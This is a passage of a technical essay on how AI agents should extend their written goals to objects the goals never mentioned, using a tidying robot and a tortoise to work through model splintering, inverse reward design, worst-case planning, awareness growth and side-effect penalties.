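For the tidying robot, the new features describe the tortoise. Environments without a tortoise have old counterparts, so R\* must score them as before. If the environments with a tortoise have none, R\* can give them any values at all. Three of the possible refactorings already lead to three different plans:

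| The robot treats the tortoise as | Addition to the reward | Best plan | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| dust | none | shove it aside | 1.4 |
| a toy | 2 for putting it in the box | box it on the way | 3.4 |
| a vase | −10 for shoving or boxing it | take the detour | 1.0 |

Whether the goal splinters depends largely on which environments the designer matches up. If q drops the tortoise from the description and keeps everything else, every new environment has an old counterpart and the only refactoring is the literal reading. De Blanc's translation also gives every new state an old counterpart, or a mixture of several, so it always returns an answer. The goal can splinter only if someone first decides that a room with a tortoise is more than a room with something extra in it.

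Familiar features can also stop occurring together, even when no new ones appear. Armstrong borrows a thought experiment about a factory that sorts "bleggs", which are blue, furred and egg-shaped, from "rubes", which are red, smooth and cube-shaped. As long as the features go together, a machine can sort by any of them. But a red cube with fur is a rube by color and shape and a blegg by texture. Armstrong's slides, *"Generalised" models*, include a harder mixture, a red, dark, furred egg that contains vanadium. Bleggs normally contain vanadium, so if the factory is sorting objects to extract it, this egg belongs with the bleggs despite its color.

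### What counts as natural

The weak point in the definition of splintering is the word "natural". Armstrong says a natural refactoring should have some properties of naturalness or simplicity, but does not specify them. If refactorings did not have to be natural, almost every reward would splinter as soon as the agent learned anything new, since the agent could assign arbitrary rewards to the new cases.

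A strict preference for the simplest extension, meaning the one with the shortest description, leads the tidying robot back to the literal reading, because the shortest extension is always the old reward with nothing added.

For the diamond maker, the result depends on the language of the description. If the language has a word for carbon, "carbon in the shape of a diamond" is short, and leaving out carbon-13 takes an extra clause. If it has only words for particular isotopes, a rule that admits only carbon-12 is shorter. The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the same problem for induction in general with the invented color "grue", which applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green and to other things if they are blue. Every green emerald examined so far is also grue, and only our choice of basic words makes "green" look simpler.

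An agent might not need to choose one candidate reward if it could tell how much the disagreement between candidates matters. Armstrong proposes a way to measure this. The agent weights each candidate by its simplicity and its fit to the old data. It finds the best score it could get under each candidate and takes the weighted average of those scores. It then subtracts the best score a single plan could get under the weighted average of the candidates. If the weights are probabilities, the result is what decision theorists call the expected value of perfect information, the expected gain from knowing which candidate is correct before acting.

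Suppose the robot gives equal weight to treating the tortoise as dust and as a vase. If it knew which was correct, it would score 1.4 by shoving the tortoise or 1.0 by taking the detour, an average of 1.2. Under the averaged reward, the shove scores 1.4 − 5 = −3.6 and the detour scores 1.0, so knowing the answer would add 0.2. If there is no detour, the robot can only shove the tortoise or leave the toy, which scores 0. Knowing the answer would then give it 1.4 or 0, an average of 0.7, while the best single plan scores 0, so the gain rises to 0.7. The two candidate rewards differ as much as before, but without the detour no plan scores close to the best under both.

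If every candidate on the list treats the tortoise as dust, the measured difference is zero and the robot detects no problem. Finding candidates that really differ is therefore a separate task, which the ACE algorithm, developed at Aligned AI, builds into training.

### Borrowing from broader kinds

A goal that has no value for tortoises might have one for a broader kind that includes them. Programs in planning research already generalize actions in this way. Tanneberg and Gienger (2023), in *Learning Type-Generalized Actions for Symbolic Planning*, gave an agent in a simulated kitchen a hierarchy of kinds and eight demonstrations, such as cutting a lettuce and blending a carrot. The agent first learned a separate action for each food. It then merged actions that had the same effects, replacing the specific foods with the lowest kind in the hierarchy that covered them. For example, it learned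 an action for cutting food in general from the actions for cutting lettuce, banana, tomato and onion.

Merging reduced 39 actions to 13. The agent solved 6 of 24 test tasks with the separate actions and 16 with the merged ones. It solved all 24 when it could also widen an action during planning if no plan would otherwise reach the goal.

Some members of a kind are exceptions. A coconut is food, but a cutting board may not be enough to cut it. Tanneberg and Gienger's agent discovers this when the cut fails or a person corrects it, and then plans to use a machete instead. This is a reasonable way to learn what an object can do, because the agent predicted a chopped coconut and can see that it does not have one. But it works poorly for learning what an object is worth. If the robot wrongly inherits "belongs in the box" for the tortoise, the tortoise ends up in the box as predicted, so the robot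 gets no sign of its mistake.

The value the tortoise inherits also depends on the hierarchy. A clockwork tortoise is a kind of toy, so the robot would box it and earn 2, which is probably right. A live tortoise is an animal, and the goal has no value for any animal. The lowest kind that covers toys, vases and tortoises might be "physical object", which also covers dust. To protect the live tortoise by inheritance, the designer would have needed a rule about animals. Such a rule is easy to add in this case, but the designer has to foresee the right broad kind.

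### Similar properties and similar uses

Similarity can supply a value even when the hierarchy does not, because a new object always has something in common with known ones. Paulius, Jelodar and Sun (2018), in *Functional Object-Oriented Network*, compared the two approaches using a record of the steps in 65 cooking videos. One version of their program copied each step to similar objects, so a recipe for kale salad also produced one for lettuce. It measured similarity from 0 to 1 by how close two words were in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. The other version replaced objects with categories, such as leafy vegetables.

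The similarity version was very sensitive to its threshold. At 0.89, the number of recorded actions grew from 866 to 5,493, and Paulius and colleagues found that lowering it to 0.88 would have made the number far larger. WordNet put some objects in the wrong categories, so the researchers corrected the assignment of 359 objects to 56 categories by hand.

They then picked 100 cooking goals at random for each of ten trials, with a random selection of ingredients and utensils. On average, the original record contained a plan for 33.5 of the goals, the similarity version for 39.5 and the category version for 75.6. No robot carried out any of these plans, so a bad substitution counted as much as a good one. Paulius and colleagues say that whether scissors can replace a knife depends on what one is cutting.

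The same is true of the tortoise. It is about the size of a toy and easy to pick up, and like a vase it can break in a fall. Its most important property is probably that it is alive, which neither a toy nor a vase is. If the robot averages the values of similar objects, a similarity weight of just over 0.04 on "vase" is enough to make it take the detour. That protects the tortoise, but a cardboard tube or an empty bottle is at least that similar to a vase, so the robot would go round those too. It needs to know which properties make a vase worth protecting, and a list of shared properties doesn't include that information.

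### The purpose behind the goal

Lawyers have long argued about how to apply rules to things their writers did not foresee. In 1958, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart argued that a general word has a core of settled cases with doubtful cases around it, and that a judge has to use something beyond the word's meaning to decide the doubtful ones.

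Lon Fuller replied that even the settled cases depend on what the rule is for. Suppose some local people want to put a working military truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but if the rule is meant to keep the park quiet and safe, there seems to be little reason to exclude a monument. By Fuller's reasoning, a robot should consider the purpose of its goal even for kinds of object that the goal names. A toy that a child is playing with is still a toy, but a robot that took it away and boxed it would annoy the people in the room even though it satisfied the goal.

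Knowing the goal's purpose would settle many of the cases above. If the diamonds are for wedding rings, carbon-13 is fine. The tidying robot's rule about vases also suggests a purpose, since the designer set the penalty for breaking one at five times the reward for boxing a toy. If the purpose is to avoid damage while tidying, the robot should not shove a tortoise to save four steps, but it can still push a dropped receipt aside.

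But the same goal can serve different purposes. The vase rule might exist because the family dislikes damage, because the vases are expensive, or because a toddler could cut a hand on the pieces. Damaging a cheap clockwork tortoise that stays in one piece would matter only for the first reason. Inferring the purpose from the goal therefore runs into Armstrong's problem again. But purposes use broader words, such as "damage" and "safety", which apply to many more kinds than "vase" does. If the designer writes the purpose down, the robot can apply it to a kind that nobody listed.

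### A language model's judgement

A language model can supply most of this information at once. Its training data includes a lot about tortoises, tidying and what upsets people, so it can place the tortoise in a broader kind, list its properties and suggest why someone might want toys in a box. It can also generate several extensions where a designer would have thought of one, which helps build the list of candidates that Armstrong's measure needs.

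The model's numbers are harder to use. The designer invented the scale on which a toy earns a reward of 2 and a step a penalty of 0.1, and a model has no obvious way to place the value of an undisturbed tortoise on it. A comparison is easier, because the robot only needs to determine whether the harm from shoving the tortoise is above 0.4, the penalty for four extra steps. It could ask the model whether the household would accept four extra steps to avoid that harm. Most models would surely answer yes for the tortoise and probably no for a receipt.

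But the answer describes a typical household, and in this one the tortoise could be a doorstop. A judgement also has no effect unless it changes what the robot does, and GPT-6 Astra hit the cat it had planned to avoid. A designer would do better to use the model's judgement to change the reward before the robot plans its route than to rely on the robot to recall it on the way.

### How preferences grow with awareness

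Economists and philosophers have studied a similar problem in people, who also come across things they had never considered. Ordinary Bayesian learning helps little because it starts from a full list of possibilities and only rules some out or reweights them. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, give the example of Columbus, who could weigh up reaching India, turning back or sinking, but could not have considered discovering a new continent.

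Their theory builds the list of possibilities from acts and consequences. A state specifies which consequence each act would have, so two acts and two consequences make four states. If the agent discovers a third consequence, there are nine. If it instead discovers a third act, there are eight, because each old state splits in two.

Karni and Vierø assume that the agent maximizes expected utility before and after the discovery, and they add conditions that link its old preferences to its new ones. One is that the agent still ranks gambles over the old consequences as it did before. When it discovers a new consequence, it must also keep its ranking of acts wherever the new states make no difference between them. From these conditions they prove that the old consequences keep their utilities and that the old states keep their relative probabilities. If π is the old probability and π\* the new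 one, then for any two old states s and t that the agent considered possible,

π(s) / π(t) = π\*(s) / π\*(t)

Suppose the robot gives the short route a 90% chance of ending well and a 10% chance of ending with a broken vase. It then realizes it might hurt a tortoise, and gives that outcome a probability of 20%. The other two outcomes share the remaining 80% in the same ratio of nine to one, so their probabilities become 72% and 8%. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) applies the same rule to the discovery of new objects. If the robot expected to find toys twice as often as vases, it should still expect that after finding its first tortoise.

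But the theorem doesn't supply the 20% or the utility of a hurt tortoise. Karni and Vierø reply that Bayesian theory doesn't supply an agent's starting probabilities either, and that in both cases one can infer the missing numbers from the agent's choices. This is a fair reply for people, who have preferences about a new thing once they know of it. But the robot's preferences come from its specification, so it has no choices about tortoises from which anyone could infer a value.

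A designer could try to fill the gap in advance. Karni and Vierø (2016) extend the theory to agents that expect to discover consequences they cannot yet imagine, and assign a utility to those consequences. For the robot, this would be a single penalty for disturbing anything outside its vocabulary. If one unlisted object in a hundred were as valuable as a vase and the rest were worthless, the average harm from disturbing one would be 0.1. A robot with its penalty set at that average would shove the tortoise, because 0.1 is less than the 0.4 the robot loses by taking a detour.

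### Objections to keeping the old comparisons

Reverse Bayesianism keeps the old comparisons fixed, but it may not be clear which comparisons those are. *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (Mahtani, 2020) presents two cases with the same form but different answers. In one, you are staying in a flat that your friend Bob rents from a landlord who also lives there. You hear singing in the shower and think it equally likely to be Bob or the landlord. Then it occurs to you that there might be another tenant. If you give a probability of 0.2 to the singer being this other tenant, it seems right to lower Bob and the landlord to 0.4 each. The probability that the singer is a tenant therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.6.

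In the other case, someone is about to toss a fair coin, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. Then you learn that some coins show Stonehenge there instead. If you give Stonehenge a probability of 0.2, heads should stay at 0.5 and the lion should fall to 0.3, because the number of possible pictures on the tails side doesn't affect how the coin lands.

In the flat, the discovery should change the ratio between the probabilities of the landlord and "a tenant", but not the ratio between those of the landlord and Bob. With the coin, it should change the ratio between heads and the lion, but not the ratio between heads and tails. The probabilities in the two cases matched exactly before the discovery, so no rule that uses only those probabilities can get both right. Mahtani argues that people already have attitudes to possibilities they have never consciously considered, and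 that these attitudes account for the difference. For example, you would be much more surprised by another tenant in a small flat you know well than in one you are visiting for the first time.

A tidying robot could face the same choice. Suppose it thinks a lump under the rug is equally likely to be a toy or a vase, and then learns that clockwork tortoises exist. It has to decide whether to take the probability it gives them from toys alone or from both toys and vases. To decide, it would need to know whether the household has more toys than it thought or the same number in more varieties.

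Philosophers disagree about how to repair the theory. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, argues that a theory of how an agent's awareness changes has to come before any rule for how its beliefs should then change. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, defends ordinary Bayesianism by arguing that becoming aware of something means learning to make finer distinctions. If that is right, the robot's possibilities always included "something on the carpet", and learning about tortoises only divides that possibility into parts, though the robot would still have to choose values for them.

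How an agent learns about a new kind can also matter. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) points out that another party may reveal a possibility for strategic reasons, and beliefs that follow the old ratios might then make no sense given what that party wants. For example, a child may tell the robot that tortoises are a kind of toy because the child wants to see it put one in the box.

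Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, make the broadest objection. They accept that the rule often looks sensible. If you think a cinema is twice as likely to show a German film as a French one, it is hard to see why remembering that dramas exist should change that. But they deny that rationality always requires following the rule. A new possibility can change how the old ones relate, so it may not be possible to separate the beliefs it affects from those it doesn't. For example, a family that lets a tortoise wander is unlikely to keep vases on the floor, so discovering the tortoise should make the robot think an unidentified lump is more likely to be a toy.

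The same can happen to values. Goal extension keeps the reward for a boxed toy at 2, but the designer chose that number for a house without a tortoise. If the tortoise might choke on a small toy, the family may now care much more about getting small toys off the floor.

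## Treating the written reward as evidence and planning for the worst

The tidying robot's designer chose a reward of 2 for a boxed toy and −10 for a broken vase while thinking of a house without a tortoise. In inverse reward design, the method of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot treats this written reward, the proxy, as evidence about the true reward, and interprets it in light of the environment the designer had in mind. The robot gives a probability to every possible true reward that fits the evidence, rather than committing to one extension of its goal. It then has to plan even though these rewards rate some outcomes differently.

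Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to how people interpret speech. If someone says that some of the apples are red, a listener usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. The robot similarly considers what other rewards the designer could have written.

### What the designer's choice reveals

The method assumes that a designer is more likely to write a proxy if it makes the robot behave well in the training environment. Let w\* be the true weights, w̃ the proxy's weights and M̃ the training environment. A robot that follows the proxy there produces a certain average amount of each feature, such as toys boxed, steps taken and vases broken. If φ̃ is the list of those amounts, the probability that the designer writes this proxy is

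P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp(β w\*ᵀφ̃)

The product w\*ᵀφ̃ is the true value of the robot's behavior, and β describes the designer's skill. A designer with β = 0 picks a proxy at random, and one with a high β almost always picks one of the best. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that some candidate w is the true reward:

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β wᵀφ̃) / Z(w)

Here P(w) is the candidate's probability before the robot sees the proxy, and Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over all the proxies the designer could have written.

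Suppose the training room has a vase on the 6-step route, and the designer can either penalize broken vases or ignore them. The robot takes a detour if there is a penalty and otherwise breaks the vase. If vases matter, the detour is worth 1.0 and breaking the vase is worth −8.6, so with β = 1 the designer almost certainly writes the penalty. If vases don't matter, the detour is still worth 1.0 but breaking the vase is worth 1.4, and the designer writes the penalty about 40% of the time. A robot that starts with even odds and then sees the penalty should raise its probability that vases matter to 71%, or to 98% if it assumes a more skilled designer, with β = 10.

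The training room has no tortoise, so a proxy that penalizes shoving tortoises leads to the same behavior there as one that doesn't. The designer's choice between them is therefore no evidence about whether tortoises matter, and the probability that they do stays at its prior value. In the formula, the tortoise's entry in φ̃ is zero for every proxy, so its weight has no effect on the exponential or on Z(w). The proxy can change the robot's estimate of that weight only if the prior P(w) links tortoises to something in the room, for example by assuming that people who protect vases are more likely to protect tortoises.

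A robot that treats the written reward as evidence interprets a missing term as a lack of information, rather than as a weight of zero as a literal robot would. It also distinguishes a vase that it avoided in training from a tortoise that never appeared in training.

The program can rarely calculate Z(w) exactly, because it would have to solve a separate planning problem for each proxy the designer might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. The first uses a random sample of proxies. The second uses inverse reinforcement learning, an established way of inferring a reward from demonstrations. The program works out how a robot with the designer's proxy would behave in training, treats that behavior as if the designer had demonstrated it β times, and infers the reward from those demonstrations.

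### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a grid on which a robot should reach a target quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava, which the designer had not considered. They measured the share of runs in which the robot entered lava.

In two easier versions, the robot's features identified the terrain directly. One included an indicator for lava, so the robot only had to treat the indicator's weight as unknown. In the other, two sensors agreed about every training cell, but at test time one identified lava as grass and the other identified it as a target. If the written reward relies on the second sensor, a robot that follows it literally drives into the lava. A robot using inverse reward design cannot tell which sensor the designer meant to rely on, so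 it heads for a cell that both identify as a target.

The harder versions had no indicator for lava. The robot observed 50 noisy numbers for each cell, whose typical values depended on the terrain. The designer wanted a reward of 1 for a target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In one version, the designer fitted a linear formula to 1,000 sample cells to predict the reward directly from the numbers. In the other, the designer trained a classifier to recognize the three known terrains and assigned the rewards to its labels.

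Inverse reward design combined with cautious planning kept robots out of the lava more often than maximizing the proxy did. With the linear formula, the results were close to those of the easier versions, even though the robot had no concept of lava. Lava produced unfamiliar combinations of numbers, and formulas that penalized those combinations fit the training behavior as well as the proxy did. A tidying robot might protect a tortoise in the same way, even if it had no concept of a tortoise.

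All the methods did worse with the classifier. A literal robot could head for lava if the classifier mistook even one nearby lava cell for a target, which carries a reward of 1. Inverse reward design also had a harder problem, because the training behavior now came from plans made over labels, while the method still searched for a linear formula over the raw numbers. It had to find a formula that reproduced the behavior and also work out how far that formula could vary. This is discouraging for household robots, many of which would rely on a classifier to identify a tortoise.

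The experiments use small grids with simple rewards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if the features were the terrain's color values, probably no linear reward would come close to the true one, and the method could not be expected to work. When they submitted the work to the NIPS conference in 2017, a reviewer called the experiments suitable as illustrations but asked for a real-world problem with a reward obtained from a person.

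### Averaging the candidates or planning for the worst

Suppose the tidying robot gives probability p to the candidate reward that subtracts 10 for shoving the tortoise, and probability 1 − p to the one in which the tortoise counts as dust. If the robot maximizes its average reward across the two candidates, the short route is worth 1.4 − 10p and the detour is worth 1.0, so it takes the detour once p exceeds 0.04. If the detour is blocked, the robot leaves the toy on the floor once p exceeds 0.14.

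This planner is fairly careful, but its behavior depends entirely on p, the probability that tortoises matter. The proxy contains no information about tortoises, so p stays at whatever value the designer gave it. The robot shoves tortoises if that value is 3% and goes around them if it is 5%.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues object that averaging discards the uncertainty they have worked to measure, because the robot acts exactly as it would if it were certain of the average reward. They use worst-case planning instead. The program draws a sample of candidate rewards from the posterior (the probabilities after the robot has seen the proxy) and chooses the plan whose lowest score across the sample is highest:

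best plan = argmax over ξ of [ min over w of wᵀφ(ξ) ]

where ξ is a course of action and φ(ξ) its feature totals. Shoving the tortoise has a worst case of 1.4 − 10 = −8.6 and the detour has 1.0, so the robot takes the detour. If the detour is blocked, it stands still for a score of 0 and the toy stays on the floor. The value of p makes no difference as long as the candidate that protects tortoises is in the sample.

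The program can also take the minimum separately at each step and add up the results. This is more cautious because the worst case can come from a different candidate at each step. Suppose the short route passes a tortoise and an unfamiliar lamp, and the robot thinks that exactly one of them is precious. Knocking into both reduces the reward by 10 under either candidate, so the worst case for the whole route is 1.4 − 10 = −8.6. Taking the minimum at each step subtracts 10 for each object and gives 1.4 − 20 = −18.6, a total that neither candidate predicts.

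In preliminary tests, the step-by-step version was nevertheless much more reliable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute this to sampling. When the program takes the minimum over the whole route, a single sampled candidate has to be bad for every kind of terrain. When it takes the minimum at each step, the bad candidate can be a different one for each kind.

The sample size therefore affects how cautious the robot is. If the candidate that protects tortoises has a probability of 1%, a sample of 10 candidates includes it about 10% of the time and a sample of 100 about 63% of the time. When the sample omits that candidate, the worst-case planner shoves the tortoise.

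### What to measure the worst case from

The choice of a worst-case planner can also depend on where the designer puts the zero. Suppose that, in the candidate where the tortoise matters, the designer expresses this as a bonus of 10 for leaving it alone instead of a penalty of 10 for shoving it. The two outcomes are still 10 apart, so a robot that knew which candidate was correct would act as before. But the worst cases change:

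| Plan | If the tortoise matters | If it is dust | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shove it | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Take the detour | 11.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The robot now shoves the tortoise. An averaging planner would not make this mistake, because it responds only to differences between plans.

The remedy is to score each plan relative to a reference point under the same candidate, such as staying in the initial state. Staying put earns the bonus of 10 if the tortoise matters, so subtracting that bonus gives −8.6 for the shove and 1.0 for the detour, and the robot again takes the detour. Staying put now scores zero under every candidate, so the robot stands still whenever every other plan might score below zero.

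Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tried comparing plans with the average features from training, and with a figure that summarizes the rewards of all possible courses of action. The training average worked best in Lavaland. They suspect this is because the test maps resembled the training map, so the robot could usually find a familiar kind of path, and they expect the best choice to vary with the situation. The training average would not fix the tortoise example, because training included no tortoise. Subtracting the average would therefore not remove the bonus, and the robot would still shove the animal.

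### Learning the weights from demonstrations

A robot that learns its reward by watching a person has the same gap in its knowledge. *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (Ellis, Wigness and colleagues, 2021) describes experiments in which a person steered a simulated ground vehicle around a part of a village that had no mud, keeping almost entirely to asphalt and off the grass. The vehicle then had to drive itself through areas with mud.

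A standard form of inverse reinforcement learning left the weight for mud at its starting value of 0, because the demonstrations gave no reason to change it. Grass got a weight of −0.304, so the vehicle preferred mud to grass.

Ellis and colleagues instead consider 64 candidate rewards, in which each terrain's weight is −2, −1, 0 or 1, and calculate the probability of each candidate from the demonstrations. They then measure the uncertainty in each terrain's weight by its entropy, scaled from 0 (certain) to 1 (completely uncertain). If the entropy reaches a threshold, the terrain gets the lowest weight, −2. Otherwise it gets the average of its possible weights. This produces a single reward before the vehicle sets out, so it doesn't have to plan with many candidates as it drives.

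They ran each method five times in each of three scenarios, once with no initial preference among terrains and once with a rough preference supplied by the designers:

| Method | Weight for mud | Time in mud in the three scenarios | Path length in the three scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 0 | 31.2%, 17.2%, 89.9% | 327, 267, 465 |
| Ellis and colleagues, no initial preference | −0.687 | 20.9%, 0%, 0% | 336, 436, 455 |
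| Ellis and colleagues, with initial preference | −1.253 | 6.2%, 0%, 0% | 343, 431, 493 |

Avoiding the mud made the path over 60% longer in the middle scenario but made little difference in the others.

The worst-case rule played no part in these results. The entropy for mud was 0.981 without an initial preference and 0.797 with one, both below the threshold of 0.99, so mud got an average weight both times. The vehicle probably avoided mud largely because the four weights the designers permitted were negative on average (−0.5). With a threshold of 0.95 and no initial preference, grass and mud would both have received −2, and the vehicle would have treated terrain it had never seen as just as bad as terrain its teacher avoided.

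The method also needs a label for the new terrain. In these tests, the simulator supplied perfect labels, including one for mud. A tidying robot would need to detect tortoises before it could be uncertain about their weight in the reward.

### Asking the designer to compare rewards

In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) gather more evidence by asking the designer to choose between rewards. Their example is a program that buys flights for a user, Alice, who would pay $5 extra to avoid a stop and $3 extra to avoid flying overnight. Alice adjusts the reward until the program picks the best flight in the training set, a $7 nonstop, and doesn't notice that she has left out overnight flights. Her final reward shows which flight was best but not how she ranks the others.

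The program therefore asks her to choose between two rewards. Under one it would buy a $6 overnight flight, and under the other an $8 daytime flight. Neither is the flight she wants, but her choice of the $8 one reveals that she dislikes flying overnight. The program chooses each question by calculating which one would, on average, provide the most information about the true reward.

Mindermann and colleagues tested this with simulated designers on sets of 100 flights and on a grid with 20 objects that the agent should approach or avoid. After as few as five answers, even randomly chosen small questions led to better decisions in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design, and carefully chosen questions improved decisions further. The program could also learn a true reward in which features interact from questions about simple linear rewards.

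The method works for overnight flights because the training set contained some. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot learn the weight of a feature that is absent from the training environment, as lava was. In a room without a tortoise, two rewards that differ only in how they value tortoises produce the same behavior, so Alice would have no basis for choosing between them until someone adds one.

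In *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, Liampas (2023) describes a program that groups the environments an agent encounters after deployment into batches, asks the designer questions about each batch and carries the updated probabilities over to the next. In one experiment, each new batch of five grids introduced new features. The program reached optimal performance after about 40 answers, compared with at most 30 when all the features were present from the start.

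This is fast learning, but the simulated designer knew the true reward, which a real designer would not. The reward also included a term for every "new" feature from the beginning, with the feature's value set to zero in the early batches. The experiment therefore measures how quickly a program can learn the weight of something it can already detect.

Until the robot has the answers, it needs to plan cautiously. Liampas compared worst-case planning, using samples of 10 and 100 candidates, with a planner that takes the average reward and subtracts its variance multiplied by 1 or 100. The planner that multiplied the variance by 1 gave the best combination of reward and certainty.

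For the tidying robot, the variance from shoving the tortoise is 100p(1 − p). With a multiplier of 1, the robot would take the detour once p exceeded about 0.004, a tenth of the threshold for plain averaging. But penalizing variance also penalizes good surprises. If touching an unfamiliar object is equally likely to earn 0 or 10, the average is 5 and the variance is 25, so the plan scores −20 even though it can do no harm.

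Liampas found that cautious robots earned much less than an averaging robot while the true reward was uncertain. With a multiplier of 100, or a worst case over 100 candidates, the cautious robots tended to stay near their starting point, a problem called "blindness to success". Liampas also warns that a robot with a large enough variance penalty might choose an action certain to do harm over a useful one with an uncertain reward.

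### An agent that avoids unprecedented events

Every method so far needs at least one candidate reward that penalizes the harm to be avoided. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an idealized agent that can avoid a harm nobody has described. The agent receives rewards as it acts and is uncertain about how the world produces them. It considers a large set of world-models and updates their probabilities as it learns. Each model predicts the next observation and reward from everything that has happened so far.

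At each step, the agent selects world-models, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds β. Here β measures the agent's caution, not the designer's skill. The agent then finds the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models. If β = 0.95, the models it ignores have a combined probability of less than 5%.

Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, either a person or a policy known to be safe. At each step, the agent randomly draws one of its world-models and one of its models of the mentor, according to their probabilities, and calculates how much reward the mentor would get. If that exceeds the agent's own worst-case reward by a random margin, the agent lets the mentor choose the action. It also does so if its worst-case reward is zero, the lowest possible.

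Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of handing over a step falls towards zero. Their main safety result concerns any event E that has never happened. With at least the following probability, the agent never causes E for the first time:

1 − (1 − β) / (c × w)

Here w is the agent's initial probability for the true world-model, and c is the agent's initial probability for an altered copy of that model, divided by w.

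To illustrate the proof, let E be "the robot shoves a tortoise". The altered copy is identical to the true world, except that every reward after the first shove is zero. Until a shove happens, the two models make the same predictions, so the robot's observations can't favor one over the other. If β is high enough, the copy stays among the models the robot considers, and any plan with an immediate shove has a worst case of zero. The robot picks a plan with a better worst case, or lets the mentor act if there isn't one.

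Nobody has to tell the agent that shoving tortoises is bad or define a tortoise for it. Its set of world-models only has to include the altered copy, which requires a limit on how hard the event is to compute. The proof also assumes that the true world is one of the agent's world-models, that the mentor's policy is one of its mentor-models, and that the rewards the agent actually receives never fall below some fixed positive amount.

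This can require extreme caution. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the true model and its copy start with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.0001. For us to be 95% sure that the robot will not be the first to shove a tortoise, β has to be at least 0.999995. Complicated events generally need a higher β than simple ones, because their altered copies start with lower probabilities. Letting the mentor make all the decisions for a long time before the agent takes over would help by raising the probability of the true model.

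The guarantee also covers only events that have never happened before. If the mentor once pushes the tortoise aside with a foot, the altered copy predicts zero rewards from then on, and the next positive reward rules that copy out. The theorem then offers no protection against a second push. The same reasoning also discourages harmless actions that have never been tried, such as putting a toy in the box upside down.

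The agent is a mathematical definition that can't be run in practice, because a computer following it exactly would have to update its beliefs over an enormous set of possible programs and search for the policy with the best worst case among them. In a forum post with the same title, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen calls the agent "definitely not tractable" and suggests replacing the set of models with an adversary that searches for a simple world-model that fits the past but in which the agent's plan turns out badly. Cohen also worries that no practical approximation will preserve the safety results, and that an agent cautious enough to be safe might never become much more capable than a person.

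### How much caution is right

In *“How conservative” should the partial maximisers be?* (2020), Armstrong objects that nobody knows how to set this approach's caution parameter. At one extreme the agent pursues its written reward regardless of the consequences, and at the other it is completely conservative. A setting in between should do better, but the best one may differ from one possible world to another, and designers can't find it by measuring the true reward because they can't fully define that reward. Armstrong asks what an agent should do if it finds a red button connected to nuclear weapons. It should press the button if that would cancel a launch, but not if it would start one.

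A more cautious setting doesn't help with the button, because it isn't clear which choice is more cautious. The tidying robot would face the same problem if it found the tortoise lying on its back. One candidate reward subtracts 10 for handling a tortoise, and another subtracts 10 for leaving it there. The worst cases are nearly equal, so the robot would choose the option with fewer steps and leave the tortoise where it is.

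Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that worst-case planning also makes the robot avoid new things that may be good, "like a giant pot of gold". If the tortoise is a clockwork toy, the robot could box it on the way and score 3.4. A worst-case planner instead takes the detour and scores 1.0, and it makes the same detour around every unfamiliar receipt if one of its candidates gives receipts a high enough value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the main solution to be asking the designer follow-up questions.

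In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, Armstrong defends averaging over the possible rewards instead. If the designer has a good reason to be conservative in some situation, they can include it in the average, and the agent can weigh it against other gains. This suits the tidying robot well because its designer only has to judge whether p is above or below 0.04, which is easy for a live tortoise or a receipt.

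Averaging still goes wrong if the candidates leave out something important, as Armstrong accepts, and so does worst-case planning over the same candidates.

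## Leaving unmentioned things as they were

The robot could, by default, leave whatever its goal does not mention as it was, instead of planning over candidate rewards. Researchers use the term "side effect" for a change that the goal did not require. To avoid side effects, the robot needs a measure of how much it has changed the room, but not an estimate of what a tortoise is worth.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the ordinary reward r:

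r − β × d(s; s′)

Here, s is the state after the robot's action, s′ is a baseline state to compare it with, d measures how far s deviates from s′, and β is the weight of the penalty. A penalty is more flexible than a ban, so an agent that has to break eggs to make an omelette can still do so if the reward for the omelette is large enough. Saving a few steps is rarely worth the penalty for breaking a vase. The tidying robot takes the detour if the penalty for shoving the tortoise is above 0.4.

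### Relative reachability

One way to measure a change is to ask whether the robot could undo it. The reachability of state y from state x is

R(x; y) = max over policies of E[γᴺ]

where N is the number of steps the robot takes to get from x to y and γ is a discount of at most 1. If γ is 1, R is the robot's best chance of ever getting there. A penalty of 1 − R(s; s′) discourages irreversible actions, but it reaches its maximum after the first one, so a robot that has broken one vase loses nothing more by breaking a hundred.

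Relative reachability avoids this by looking at every state the robot could reach before and after:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0), summed over all states y

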